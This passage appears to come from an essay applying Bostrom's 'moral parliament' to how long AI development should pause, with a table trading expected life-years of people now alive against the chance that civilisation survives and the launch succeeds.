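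Bostrom refers to a third method, the moral parliament, in which each view gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. They can't win just by naming a larger number, but they can trade what matters less to their view for what matters more. The table shows what they would bargain over, using a 20% starting risk, 10% progress, the real death rate and a background risk to civilisation of 0.1% a year.

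| Length of pause | Expected years for people now alive | Chance that civilisation survives and the launch succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1,134 | 81.3% |
| 11 years | 1,217 | 92.9% |
| 17 years | 1,205 | 95.0% |
| 29 years | 1,139 | 96.2% |

Neither side would vote for a pause of eight months. Lengthening the pause from 11 years to 17 would lower the life expectancy of people now alive by only 1%, and would give the impersonal side nearly two-thirds of what it could gain from going to 29. A parliament with equal numbers of delegates from each side might well settle near 17 years. Delegates for the old and the sick would resist, since six more years of waiting would be worse for someone of 85 than for the average person.

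Bostrom's paper contains no such bargain, and one reader joked that a faction of Bostrom's own parliament had staged a coup. Delegates would have less to bargain over if safety research went faster. At 50% progress a year, the best wait is 4.3 years for one side and 7 years for the other.
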